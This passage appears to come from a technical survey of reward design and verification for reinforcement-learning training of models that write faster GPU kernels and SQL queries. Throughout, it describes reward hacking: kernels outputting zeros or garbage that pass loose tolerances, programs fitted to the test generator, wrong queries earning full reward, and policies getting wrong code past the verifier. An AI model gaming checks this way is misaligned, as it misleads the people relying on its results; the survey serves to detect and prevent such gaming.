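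Their most direct remedy was to sample more rollouts for each prompt. As the table shows, this helps most with problems the model solves occasionally and does little for problems that are far too hard for it. More rollouts also give a better estimate of the group's mean, which matters when timing noise affects the scores. But each update then covers fewer problems. With sixteen rollouts of about 10,000 tokens each, one update covered roughly three problems.

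The researchers also used larger training batches, so that noise in any one group affected the update less. They report that this improved correctness by 10 to 25 per cent, depending on the reward. It raised the share of solutions that were correct and in the fastest half by up to 35 per cent, and the share in the fastest 30 per cent by up to 60 per cent. These gains are relative, but they are as large as many of the differences between reward rules.

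Another change was to stop dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. In a group of sixteen rollouts where a pass scores 1 and a failure −1, eight passes would each have an advantage of +1 with or without the division. A single pass would have an advantage of +1.88 without the division and +3.87 with it. The division therefore roughly doubles the weight of a lone pass, whether it is a real discovery or an ordinary program that met the speed threshold because the machine happened to be running fast.

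Chambon and colleagues changed the treatment of length as well. Many implementations divide each rollout's contribution by its own length, so a failed attempt of 20,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a failed attempt of 2,000 tokens gets. With sparse rewards, the model can then drift into long and fruitless reasoning. The researchers divided by a fixed 32,768 tokens instead. They also weighted the group's mean score by length:

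Aᵢ = rᵢ − (L₁r₁ + … + Lₙrₙ) / (L₁ + … + Lₙ)

Here Lᵢ is the number of tokens in rollout i. With this weighting, the upward and downward pushes on tokens cancel out across the group.

Finally, the researchers discarded groups of rollouts more than 30 updates old, which improved scores by 5 per cent. The software generates rollouts and updates the model at the same time, so a group may wait in a queue before the trainer uses it. The load on the test machines changes in the meantime, and older timings may not be comparable with new ones. For the same reason, the researchers did not store old rollouts for reuse. They give no separate figures for the extra rollouts, the standard deviation or the treatment of length, so it is unclear how much each of those contributed.

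Liu and colleagues found a further weakness in subtracting the group mean from each reward. A rare success raises the mean and so reduces its own advantage. They instead compared each rollout with the mean of the others, which is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary advantage by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of rollouts in the group. In a full group of sixteen, this increases the advantage by only 7 per cent. But their policy revised each GPU kernel over three turns, and some rollouts ended early. If only two were left at the last turn, the correction would double the advantage. With the ordinary mean, the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch stopped improving after about 200 steps. That share was higher at every turn with the correction.

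### Grading the failures

None of these changes helps when all sixteen rollouts fail and score the same. A builder can break the tie by scoring some failures higher than others. *RLPF* (2026) ranks failed programs by how far the software gets in extracting code from the answer, compiling it and running it. It ranks correct programs by speed, relative to a baseline and an expert solution. The policy can therefore learn to write code that compiles before it has written anything correct.

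*LASER* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to database queries. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to rewrite slow SQL, using 11,675 slow queries that they had generated. A failed rewrite gets one of three penalties. An equivalent rewrite gets a reward of tanh(ln(T₀/T)), where T₀ is the original running time and T is the new one, and this reward is tripled if the rewrite is faster. The table shows the rewards for various outcomes.

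| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No recognisable SQL in the answer | −3 |
| SQL that fails to run | −2.5 |
| Runs, but returns different results | −1.5 |
| Equivalent, half the speed | −0.6 |
| Equivalent, same speed | 0 |
| Equivalent, twice the speed | +1.8 |
| Equivalent, four times the speed | +2.65 |

This reward is still a gate because every equivalent query scores at least −1 and every wrong query scores at most −1.5, regardless of speed.

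Graded penalties can reinforce incorrect rewrites. If seven rewrites fail to run and the eighth runs but returns the wrong rows, the eighth scores well above the group's mean, and the update makes it more likely. This helps early in training, because a model must be able to write valid SQL before it can write equivalent SQL. But on queries where the model never finds an equivalent rewrite, training keeps reinforcing wrong ones that run. Unlike an additive blend, graded penalties don't favour the faster of these wrong rewrites.

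Li and colleagues also give some queries more rollouts than others. Each query first gets a small trial batch. Most of the remaining rollouts then go to queries where every trial rewrite failed to run, the model was unsure what to write, or the scores varied widely. This rule can miss queries where every trial rewrite runs but returns wrong results. Those rewrites all score −1.5, so the query gets no priority for failed runs or varied scores, although it may need the extra attempts just as much.

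### The lone survivor

Li and colleagues noticed a problem that arises when one rewrite in a group succeeds and the rest fail. Suppose seven rollouts in a group of eight have the same score and the eighth scores d higher. The mean is d/8 above the seven, so the eighth is 7d/8 above the mean. The standard deviation is √7·d/8. Dividing one by the other gives

(7d/8) / (√7·d/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

Because the gap d cancels out, the update can reinforce a slowdown as strongly as a large speedup. A rewrite that runs at half the original speed gets an advantage of 2.65 if the other seven fail to run, and so does one that runs four times faster than the original if the other seven are equivalent but no faster.

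Their remedy, called the *anchored group advantage*, mixes the usual advantage with a term based on the score itself:

Bᵢ = (1 − λ)(rᵢ − mean) / σ + λ√n (rᵢ − b) / S

Here σ is the group's standard deviation, λ is a mixing weight, b is a fixed baseline and S is a scaling constant, not a speedup. The researchers set λ to 0.5, b to 0 and S to 3. They then subtract the group's average B from each Bᵢ, so that the advantages add up to zero. The next table shows the calculation for the two cases above and a third.

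| Group of eight | Usual advantage | Anchored, before the subtraction | Anchored, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven fail to run, one is equivalent at half speed | 2.65 | 1.04 | 2.11 |
| Seven are equivalent at the same speed, one is four times faster | 2.65 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Seven contain no SQL, one is equivalent at the same speed | 2.65 | 1.32 | 2.56 |

Before the subtraction, the anchor works as intended, and the breakthrough gets about two and a half times the advantage of the slow survivor. The subtraction removes most of that difference, because the average B is strongly negative in a group full of failures, and subtracting it raises the survivor's advantage again. In the third case, a rewrite that achieves nothing gets a larger advantage than the breakthrough.

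The algebra explains why. The baseline b appears in every Bᵢ, so it drops out when the average is subtracted, and what remains is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) × [(1 − λ)/σ + λ√n/S]

The anchored advantage mixes the advantage divided by the standard deviation with the undivided advantage. It reduces the effect of small differences, but contains no absolute standard of quality. If seven rewrites run at the original speed and one is 5 per cent faster, perhaps only because of timing noise, the usual advantage is still 2.65, but the anchored one is about 1.38. The benefit is probably much the same as the one Chambon and colleagues sought by dropping the division entirely.

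The change helped when Li and colleagues tested it on DSB, a benchmark of complex analytical queries with unevenly distributed data. The full 14-billion-parameter system produced equivalent rewrites for 83 per cent of queries and cut the average running time from 44.9 to 10.4 seconds. Without the anchored advantage, equivalence was 75 per cent and the average time was 13.4 seconds. With uniform rollouts instead of the uneven allocation, the figures were 70 per cent and 16.6 seconds. A version trained with plain GRPO reached 67 per cent and 18.6 seconds. DSB has only 37 query templates, so a gap of 8 points is about three queries.

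Equivalence fell the most, to 64 per cent, when the model skipped supervised training on rewrites and explanations written by DeepSeek-R1 before reinforcement learning. A model that already writes some equivalent queries will have fewer groups in which every query fails, so supervised examples may help more with a sparse reward than any change to the advantage formula.

A collapsed reward is a more direct way to stop rewarding rewrites that are equivalent but slow. It scores them the same as failures, so a group with one slow rewrite and seven failures has zero advantages. But this brings back the original problem of groups with no signal. The builder has to decide whether an equivalent but slow rewrite is a useful step towards a fast one or a behaviour to avoid.

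### Correctness first, speed later

Another way to get a signal early is to begin with an easier goal. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *E3-Rewrite*, trained a model to rewrite SQL queries in two stages. In the first, they rewarded it only for queries that would run and were equivalent to the original, as judged by a mixture of formal proof, a language model's opinion and test runs. Once the model met these requirements consistently, they added a reward for lower cost:

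r = w₁ × equivalent + w₂ × executable + w₃ × saving

The saving is the relative reduction in the database's estimate of the query's cost, or zero if the estimate rises. The second stage can also include some first-stage examples, so that the model doesn't forget what it learned about correctness.

In its second stage, this reward is an additive blend because it gives credit for the saving whether or not the query is equivalent. The first stage makes this less dangerous. By the time the model can earn anything for speed, most groups should contain some equivalent rewrites, which will usually score higher than a fast but wrong one. However, this protection depends on the model's average performance. If the model still cannot rewrite a particular query correctly, the fastest wrong rewrite that runs gets the highest reward.

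Xu and colleagues report high equivalence on TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business queries:

| System | Equivalent rewrites | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.6% | 29.67 s |
| Without reinforcement learning | 90.1% | 32.29 s |
| Without the execution plan in the prompt | 100% | 39.56 s |
| Without retrieved examples | 96.5% | 35.39 s |
| Base model alone | 84.8% | 56.71 s |

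The original queries averaged 78.81 seconds. Reinforcement learning raises equivalence by 9.5 points but saves less than 3 seconds. Showing the model the database's execution plan had a larger effect on speed. The second row shows results without any reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not test the order of the stages. Testing the order would require a run with all three rewards active from the start, which the researchers do not report.

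It's also unclear how well the 99.6 per cent would carry over to other queries. Li and colleagues object that E3-Rewrite was trained on data built from the templates of the benchmarks used to evaluate it. They trained a plain GRPO system to stand in for it, and that system reached only 67 per cent on DSB, compared with the 98.8 per cent that Xu and colleagues report for E3-Rewrite. This isn't a replication, because the two systems used different models, data and equivalence checks, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

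### Unlocking speed one query at a time

A single switch from correctness to speed applies to every query at once, even though the model may have learned to rewrite only some of them correctly. Huang and Miao make the switch separately for each group of rollouts. Their system, SPA, has four goals in a fixed order: the rewrite must be valid SQL, must be equivalent, must make the database choose a different execution plan, and must run faster. The reward for each goal is available only if at least a share τ of the group has met every earlier goal.

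Let v, e and p be 1 if a rollout is valid, equivalent and plan-changing, and 0 otherwise, and let Rᵥ, Rₑ and Rₚ be the rewards for those goals. Let Gᵥ be 1 if at least a share τ of the group is valid, and 0 otherwise, with Gₑ and Gₚ defined in the same way. The reward for one rollout is

r = v·Rᵥ + Gᵥ·e·Rₑ + Gᵥ·Gₑ·p·Rₚ + Gᵥ·Gₑ·Gₚ·s

where s is a speed score between −1 and 1 that ignores changes of up to 10 per cent. The last term contains neither e nor p. Taken literally, it would pay a wrong query for being fast as soon as enough of the group was correct. SPA avoids this by measuring speed only for rewrites that have individually passed the equivalence and plan checks. Anyone who reimplements the formula has to keep that condition, because the group gates do not replace the gate on each program.

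Huang and Miao illustrate the rule with eight rollouts and a threshold of 25 per cent, so at least two rollouts must meet each goal to unlock the next. Six of the eight are valid SQL, which unlocks the equivalence reward. Only one is equivalent to the original, so the rewards for a new plan and for speed stay locked, even if that rewrite runs twenty times faster.

The lone equivalent rewrite still gets the highest reward. If validity and equivalence are worth one point each, it scores 2, the five valid but wrong rewrites score 1, and the two invalid ones score 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.88, +0.21 and −1.46. The update strongly favours the equivalent rewrite, whether it is fast or slow, and slightly favours the wrong ones that run. The group gate removes any incentive to be fast on a query that the model cannot yet rewrite reliably. The drawback is that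 the model may never get a reward for speed on a hard query, where equivalent rewrites remain rare.

The threshold matters greatly. The next table compares versions of the 8-billion-parameter model on DSB, which SPA did not use for training. The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of all rewrites that were both valid and equivalent. The original queries took 21.23 seconds on average, and the researchers counted a failed or wrong rewrite as taking as long as the original query.

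| Model | Valid | Equivalent, among valid | Valid and equivalent, among all | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 84.6% | 87.9% | 74.4% | 21.25 s |
| Supervised training only | 61.5% | 75.0% | 46.2% | 21.28 s |
| SPA, threshold 25% | 92.3% | 55.6% | 51.3% | 28.26 s |
| SPA, threshold 50% | 94.9% | 67.6% | 64.1% | 13.20 s |
| SPA, threshold 75% | 84.6% | 63.6% | 53.8% | 21.18 s |

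At 25 per cent, the model received speed rewards before it was reliable, and both correctness and speed suffered. At 75 per cent, speed rewards were too rare to have much effect. However, the percentages are based on 39 queries, and one query that times out at 300 seconds adds 7.7 seconds to the average, so one or two queries could account for much of the difference in speed.

Correct rewrites rose from about 46 per cent of the 39 queries after supervised training to about 64 per cent in the full system, which adds reinforcement learning. Equivalence among valid rewrites nevertheless fell from 75.0 to 67.6 per cent. The supervised model produced valid SQL for only 24 queries, and 18 of those rewrites were equivalent. The full system produced 37 valid rewrites, of which 25 were equivalent. A rate calculated only over valid outputs can fall simply because the model now produces valid SQL for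 queries on which it used to fail.

The untrained model produced 29 correct rewrites, more than the full system, but did not make any query twice as fast. The parts of SPA aimed at speed seem to make the small model somewhat less likely to produce correct rewrites. Without the reward for changing the execution plan, it produced 31 correct rewrites, but the average time was 21.49 seconds, no better than the original.

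The same trade-off appears in SPA's final training stage. Huang and Miao collect the model's rewrites that were equivalent to the original query but slower, and keep those for which another rollout in the same group was clearly faster. This selects queries on which the model can succeed but does not do so reliably, which are the most likely to produce unequal scores. The slow rewrites also become new training queries, since each is a valid query with a known faster equivalent. Without this stage, the 8-billion-parameter model had 29 correct rewrites and an average time of 21.55 seconds.

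With a larger model, correctness and speed improved together. Untrained Qwen3-32B produced 22 correct rewrites for the 39 queries, and the SPA version produced 32, while the average time fell from 21.70 to 6.96 seconds. But about one in six of the SPA version's rewrites was still invalid or wrong. The gate controls the reward during training and cannot guarantee that any later output is correct, so a deployed system still has to check each rewrite before using it.

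### Limiting the error rate

All the designs so far fix the penalty for wrong code in advance. The alternative is to fix how much wrong code is acceptable and let training find the penalty. With q as the speed score and c as the verifier's verdict, the task becomes:

maximise the average of q, subject to P(c = 0) ≤ δ

where δ might be 5 per cent. The standard method turns the limit into a price, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. Each rollout earns

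r = q − m(1 − c)

so a wrong program pays m. After each batch, the training software compares the share of wrong programs, w, with the limit and adjusts the price:

m ← max(0, m + η(w − δ))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. If the policy's error rate exceeds the limit, m rises until correctness adds more to the reward than speed does, and if the rate stays below the limit, m falls. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) derives the same rule for agents that must not overspend a budget. The derivation implies that the violation rate equals the limit wherever the multiplier settles at a positive value below any cap. A policy trained with a 5 per cent limit would therefore tend to make errors at the full 5 per cent rate if they allow faster code.

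At any given moment, this reward ranks programs exactly as an additive blend with weight m/(1 + m) on correctness would, so m = 1 corresponds to equal weights. With the multiplier, the builder doesn't have to guess that weight, but a wrong program that is fast enough can still outrank a correct one while m is below 1.

A limit on the average error rate also allows errors to be concentrated on some problems, which a gate on each program would not. For example, a policy can meet a 5 per cent limit with an error rate of 1 per cent on nine-tenths of the problems and 41 per cent on the rest. The budget-aware method keeps a separate multiplier for each budget level, and a builder could keep one for each type or difficulty of problem. That would reduce the concentration of errors, but would still allow some in each category.

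More seriously, the method keeps the blend's weakness in groups with no correct program. Every rollout in such a group receives the same penalty m, and subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it, so even a very high multiplier does not discourage the fastest wrong program.

The remedy is to keep the gate and let the multiplier set only the penalty:

r = c·q − m(1 − c)

With m fixed at 1, this is the two-gate reward from the previous section. Raising m makes the policy more cautious. Suppose a safe rewrite has a speed score of 0.2 and a risky one scores 0.8 if it works. The risky rewrite is worth trying if it succeeds at least 67 per cent of the time at m = 1, or 87.5 per cent at m = 4. This combination follows from the formulas and has not yet been tested experimentally.

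Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel out the multiplier on the error penalty. In a group where all programs are equally fast and only some are wrong, the multiplier scales both the differences in score and their standard deviation, so raising it changes nothing. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the general form of this effect, in which changing one multiplier also alters the influence of the other goals. To avoid this, it calculates and normalises separate advantages for reward and violations, then applies the multiplier. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same order to train robots, because a fixed penalty makes the result depend on a weight chosen by hand.

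The multiplier also depends on the verifier's count of errors. If the policy finds a way to get wrong programs accepted, the measured error rate falls, and so does the multiplier. The penalty then weakens for every kind of error while the true error rate is rising.

The closest match to program optimisation comes from scientific computing. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to choose between numerical methods during a simulation. The policy learns to minimise computation, while a multiplier keeps the average violation of an accuracy tolerance near a set level. The paper's term for this is a soft constraint. It suits simulations better than database queries, because a slightly larger numerical error may be tolerable in a simulation, but one missing row makes a query's answer wrong.

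*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) applies multipliers to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model that can ask questions before it writes a program. One multiplier limits the number of questions and another limits the number of turns. Correctness remains part of the reward, and neither multiplier limits how often the code may be wrong. Nobody seems to have published a trial that limits the error rate while training a model to write faster programs.

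## Comparing a candidate's output with the reference

All the reward rules so far take the verifier's verdict as given. The commonest verifier reaches that verdict by running both programs and comparing what they return:

1. A generator produces an input, such as a list of numbers, a pair of matrices or a filled database.
2. The test software runs the candidate on one copy of the input and saves the output.
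3. It runs the reference on another copy. For competition problems, a stored expected output takes the place of this step.
4. It compares the two outputs by a fixed rule, which may demand exact equality or allow small numerical differences.
5. It repeats the procedure with new inputs. One mismatch or crash rejects the candidate, and a candidate that passes every round counts as correct.

### How many tests are enough

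Suppose a bug affects a share p of the inputs that the generator produces. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of inputs affected | 5 tests | 100 tests | 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 95% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 74% |

As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/p tests to bring the chance of a miss down to 5 per cent.

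By this arithmetic, the five random inputs in KernelBench look far too few. Ouyang and colleagues defend the number with an experiment on 100 generated kernels. Fifty returned correct values on all of 100 random inputs, 19 returned wrong values on every one, and the other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed some inputs and failed others, so five tests would have accepted the same kernels as a hundred. With only 50 accepted kernels, though, the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6 per cent. All the inputs also had the same size and came from the same random distribution.

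Those kernels' authors had not been trained against the test, and such training weakens the guarantee. The formula applies to a single bug that exists before the tests are drawn, but a policy may make 500 attempts at a problem. If each attempt were wrong in a different way on 1 per cent of inputs, keeping the chance of accepting any of them below 5 per cent would take about 920 tests per attempt, not 300.

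For fast programs, running 920 tests may be practical. But training changes which bugs the policy produces. The wrong programs that earn reward are mostly those with a small p, and each update makes programs like them more likely. A program that fails only on inputs the generator never produces has a p of zero, so its chance of passing, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 1 for any number of tests. The fake sort in the introduction was such a program. Drawing fresh inputs for each attempt stops the policy from fitting particular test cases, but the policy can still fit the generator. Once p has reached zero, only a wider range of inputs or a stricter comparison will help.

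### Numerical tolerance

Exact equality is the wrong rule for most GPU kernels, because computers round the result of each arithmetic step and the order of the steps affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps about seven decimal digits in the 32-bit format and two or three in the common 16-bit formats.

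A fast kernel usually splits a long sum among many threads, so it adds the terms in a different order from the reference. In one KernelBench task, each output entry is a sum of 131,072 products. Because of rounding, a correct kernel will almost certainly differ from PyTorch in the last digits of many entries.

Verifiers therefore allow a tolerance. PyTorch's standard comparison, `allclose`, accepts two outputs if every pair of matching entries x and y satisfies

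|x − y| ≤ a + r|y|

Here a is the absolute tolerance and r is the relative tolerance. The relative tolerance lets the allowed difference grow with the size of the numbers. The absolute tolerance is needed for values near zero, where a harmless difference, such as that between 0 and 0.00000001, would fail a purely relative test. The table applies the rule with a and r both set to 0.01, then both set to 0.0001.

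| Case | One output | Other output | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 16-bit results, one rounding step apart | 1.000 | 1.001 | Accept | Reject |
| Result 1.5 per cent too high | 1.000 | 1.015 | Accept | Reject |
| Tiny value replaced by zero | 0.0000025 | 0 | Accept | Accept |

The loose limit wrongly accepts the second case, and the tight limit wrongly rejects the first. Both accept the third because the absolute tolerance is much larger than the value being checked.

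This third case has occurred in practice. Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so in a long row each share is tiny. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) examines a KernelBench softmax task with 393,216 numbers in each row. A typical correct output is 0.0000025, about four thousand times smaller than the tolerance of 0.01 for 16-bit formats, so an output of all zeros passes. Two generated kernels passed in this way without computing the softmax.

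Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel in which the company's agent combined a matrix multiplication, dropout and a softmax over 16,384 classes. The kernel appeared to run 104 times faster than PyTorch, but it had requested 256 bytes more on-chip memory than the GPU has, and its output was garbage. It still passed the correctness check because the correct values were around 0.00006 and the tolerance was 0.001. The engineers noticed the error only because the speed was implausible.

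Wafer responded by running each kernel several times on the same input and requiring bit-identical outputs. This check catches kernels that read leftover memory, whose contents change between runs. It misses kernels that always return zeros, and it rejects correct kernels whose threads add numbers in an order that varies between runs.

A more direct remedy is to scale the tolerance to the output. If the verifier allows an error of 1 per cent of the reference's typical magnitude, instead of a fixed 0.01, an all-zero output fails however small the correct values are. *KernelBenchX* (2026), a later kernel benchmark, uses measures of this kind for quantisation tasks, in which kernels deliberately use low-precision numbers. An output must point in nearly the same direction as the reference's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to 0.95 depending on the task. Its total error must be at most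 5 to 10 per cent of the reference's total magnitude, and its root-mean-square error must also stay within a limit. A kernel that doubles every correct value has a cosine similarity of 1, but it fails because its relative error is 100 per cent.

A fixed tolerance can also be too tight. *The FM Agent* (2025), which tests an automated system on the hardest KernelBench tasks, lowers the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 and describes the new value as matching 16-bit precision. But neighbouring 16-bit numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so a 16-bit result that is off by one rounding step would fail. The lower tolerance suits 32-bit outputs better.

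*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) sets a separate tolerance for each operation and number format. The reference runs in 64-bit arithmetic, so its rounding error is negligible until the final conversion to the candidate's format. According to Sarkar, benchmarks typically allow between ten and a thousand times the error that a correct kernel makes. A builder can measure that error by running several trusted implementations and set the tolerance slightly above it.

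### Input sizes and values in kernel tests

Even with a well-chosen tolerance, a comparison cannot detect a bug that the test inputs never trigger. The original version of KernelBench, a widely used protocol, gave each task one fixed input size and filled the inputs with random numbers, usually from a standard normal distribution. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a revision of these inputs, and the tolerance has also changed.

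| | As first published | Since revised |
|---|---|---|
| Input size | One per task | One per task, often larger |
| Input values | Usually normal | Normal by default, with other distributions as an option |
| Tolerance | 0.01 | 0.0001 for 32-bit, 0.01 for 16-bit |
| Tasks with nearly constant output | Included | Many repaired, a few replaced |

The last row comes from an audit by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR removed 43 tasks from its own copy of the benchmark, including some whose outputs were smaller than the tolerance and some whose outputs barely changed with the input. One type of task took the mean of a softmax, whose outputs always add up to 1, so the mean depends only on how many there are. A kernel that returns this constant is correct for every input, so comparing outputs can't rule it out, but rewarding it teaches the policy nothing about writing kernels.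 The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired most such tasks, for example by reordering operations that had cancelled each other out. It kept some drastic reductions because real models contain them.

The optional distributions matter because normally distributed inputs can hide a bug. RMSNorm, a common operation in language models, divides each row by the square root of the mean of its squared entries. One of the faulty kernels Sarkar tested leaves out the square root. With standard normal inputs, the mean square and its root are both close to 1, so the error is small. With inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean square is about 0.33 and its root about 0.58, so the faulty output is 1.7 times too large.

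*KernelBenchX* runs every task both on normal inputs and on inputs in which about one value in a thousand is 50 times larger. For RMSNorm, the larger values raise the mean square to about 3.5, which would also expose the missing square root.

Other bugs appear only at certain input sizes. Kernels process data in blocks, and when a row does not fill its last block, the kernel must pad the empty slots with a value that leaves the result unchanged. For softmax, that value is minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total. If a kernel pads with zero instead, a row of three zeros with one padded slot gives shares of one quarter each rather than the correct one third. The error does not occur when the row fills its blocks exactly, because no padding is needed.

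Sarkar tested this padding bug as one of nine faulty kernels, along with 15 correct ones. The generator drew row lengths from a list that mixed ordinary values such as 256 with awkward ones such as 1, 3 and 1,025. The padding bug failed 13 of 30 tests on the mixed list, 6 of 10 on awkward sizes only, and none of 10 on ordinary sizes only. The new checks rejected all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. A check with one fixed size had accepted all nine faulty kernels. Sarkar wrote the bugs deliberately, basing them on documented mistakes by language models, so the experiment shows which errors a fixed-size check can miss but not how often models make them.

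KernelBench's rules allow kernels written only for the stated size, so adding new sizes to its tests would falsely reject such kernels. The prompt would first have to state the range of sizes the kernel must handle.

Developers can also test a kernel inside the software that will use it. For *RealisticTritonBench*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 31 tasks from real code changes to PyTorch and two systems that run language models. They ran ordinary unit tests on each generated kernel, then inserted it into the original system and measured whether the AI model running there was still as accurate. It was in only 47.65 per cent of cases. Such a test covers realistic sizes and values without anyone having to list them, but it is slow, and an error that affects only rare inputs may not change the accuracy score.

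### Building tests for ordinary programs

For ordinary programs, exact comparison usually works, and the hard part is finding inputs that expose mistakes. Chambon and colleagues used a language model to create the 430,215 correctness tests they added to their competition problems, but not to supply the expected answers. They gave the model the problem statement and one verified human solution, and asked it to write a program that generates random valid inputs.

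For each problem, the researchers sampled ten such generators. Each generator produced 15 inputs, a mix of edge, small and typical cases, for up to 150 new tests per problem. They then ran up to ten verified human solutions on those inputs. They kept a generator's tests only if at least two solutions gave identical outputs on all 15 inputs, and used those outputs as the expected answers. About 73 per cent of the generators passed this filter, and 90 per cent of the problems gained at least one set of tests.

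Agreement between two programs is weak evidence on its own, since both may share a mistake. When a solution recorded as correct fails a new test, there are several possible explanations. The test may break a rule of the problem, the solution may contain a bug that nobody had noticed, or the problem may have several valid answers. The researchers therefore filtered again at three levels:

- **Tests.** They removed a new test if more than 20 per cent of the correct solutions ran out of time on it, or if more than 40 per cent crashed or gave a different answer. A cap on removals kept a problem from losing most of its new tests.
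- **Solutions.** They dropped any supposedly correct solution that failed the remaining tests, and any supposedly incorrect one that passed them all.
- **Problems.** They dropped a problem if it lost more than a quarter of its correct solutions, kept fewer than five, or still let through more than 5 per cent of its known incorrect ones.

On a sample of 257 problems, the new tests cut the average share of incorrect human submissions that passed from 8.27 per cent to 2.11 per cent. The number of problems whose tests passed more than 5 per cent of incorrect submissions fell from 81 to 27. But before the filtering, the new tests rejected about 10 per cent of the solutions recorded as correct, up from almost none.

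Some of those rejections were correct. On one problem, a valid new test exposed bugs in 7 per cent of the accepted solutions. But on others, the generated inputs broke the problem's stated limits or were so large that most correct solutions timed out. Without the filter, stricter tests would have penalised the policy for correct code.

The filter also tends to remove problems with several valid answers, because the comparison accepts only one output. Keeping them would require a custom checker that tests whether an answer is valid instead of whether it matches. Some problems with weak original tests dropped out because the model could not write a usable generator for them.

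Training Qwen 2.5 7B on the improved tests, which include large inputs, raised its correctness by 3.4 points even without a speed reward. However, the researchers scored both versions of the model on the improved tests, which resemble the second version's training tests. On LiveCodeBench, with a ten-second limit, the score fell from 44.2 to 42.1 per cent with the same change in tests. The drop is within the noise, but the results don't show a general gain in programming ability. The clearer benefit of the improved tests is that the reward follows correctness more closely.

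When the task is to rewrite an existing program, the builder needs only test inputs, because running the reference produces the expected outputs. The inputs must still be ones the program is supposed to handle. On an invalid input, a correct fast program may behave differently from the reference, and the comparison would wrongly reject it.

### Comparing query results

A database query returns a table, and there are three common ways to decide whether two tables match. *Set* comparison ignores both the order of the rows and how often each one appears. *Multiset* comparison ignores the order but counts repetitions. *Ordered* comparison requires the same rows in the same sequence. If the original query returns the rows Oslo, Oslo, Rome, a candidate that returns Rome, Oslo passes only the set comparison, and one that returns Oslo, Rome, Oslo fails only the ordered comparison.

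| Rewritten query returns | Set | Multiset | Ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, Rome | Match | No match | No match |
| Rome, Oslo, Oslo | Match | Match | No match |
| Oslo, Oslo, Rome | Match | Match | Match |

Set comparison is too weak for speed training because it ignores duplicate rows. Removing duplicates takes a database extra work, so a rewrite that drops the instruction to remove them is faster and still passes. Multiset comparison, which counts duplicates but ignores order, is right for a query that does not specify an order, since the database may then return the rows in any sequence.

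An ORDER BY clause doesn't determine the order of tied rows. If a query sorts customers by city, two customers from Oslo may appear in either order, so a strict ordered comparison could reject a correct result. The verifier should check that the sorted column has the same sequence of values and compare the full rows as a multiset. If the query also keeps only the first ten rows and there is a tie at the cut-off, more than one set of rows can be correct. The builder then has to add a tie-breaking column to the sort or drop the query.

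Some verifiers store a hash, a short fingerprint of the original query's result, so that they don't have to run the original again for each rewrite. *Diff-SQL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this when training a 7-billion-parameter model to repair faulty query rewrites. A hash changes completely if a single digit changes, so comparing hashes cannot allow a tolerance. For results with decimal fractions, the verifier has to round the values before hashing, and even then two nearly equal values can round in different directions. If row order does not matter, the verifier also has to sort the rows before hashing.

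Whatever the comparison rule, matching results on a single database are weak evidence that the candidate is correct. One database counts as one test in the miss formula, even if it holds 26 million rows. A large and varied database will expose many mistakes, but it cannot expose one that depends on a pattern it doesn't contain.

*Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a wrong query that earned full reward. The company trained models to turn questions in ordinary language into database queries. One question asked how much a customer spends on average per book order. The correct query added up the prices of the items in each order and then averaged the totals, while the wrong one averaged the prices of the individual items. In the training database, each of the customer's orders contained a single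 item, so both queries returned the same number.

In a pilot run, Thinking Machines checked each query that had earned a positive reward with a solver, which searches for a database on which that query and the correct one return different results (see the next section). It found that 32.8 per cent of them were not equivalent to the correct query. The rate may be different for query rewriting, where the model can see the original query and copy its logic, but a speed reward adds an incentive to leave out parts of that logic.

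Enlarging a test database by copying its rows does little to expose wrong rewrites, because the copies contain few new combinations of values. Lin and colleagues replicated records to make three of their test databases ten times larger, which is useful for timing because queries run longer. A database meant to catch wrong rewrites needs rows chosen to include cases such as orders with several items, missing values, duplicates, ties, and numbers on either side of each filter's threshold. The original query should also return some rows, since two very different queries agree whenever both return nothing. Keeping some of these databases hidden from the policy is part of auditing the gate, which a later section covers.

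Lin and colleagues also asked four large, capable models to rewrite 300 PostgreSQL queries for speed. Between 17 and 43 per cent of the rewrites, depending on the model, failed to run or returned different results. Each comparison used one database, so the true share of wrong rewrites may be higher.

### When a run times out

If either query times out, the two results can't be compared, but the reward rule still has to cover the case. Huang and Miao set a limit of 120 seconds when training SPA. If the original query times out, they skip the whole group of rollouts. If only the rewrite times out, they count it as a failure and give it a negative signal.

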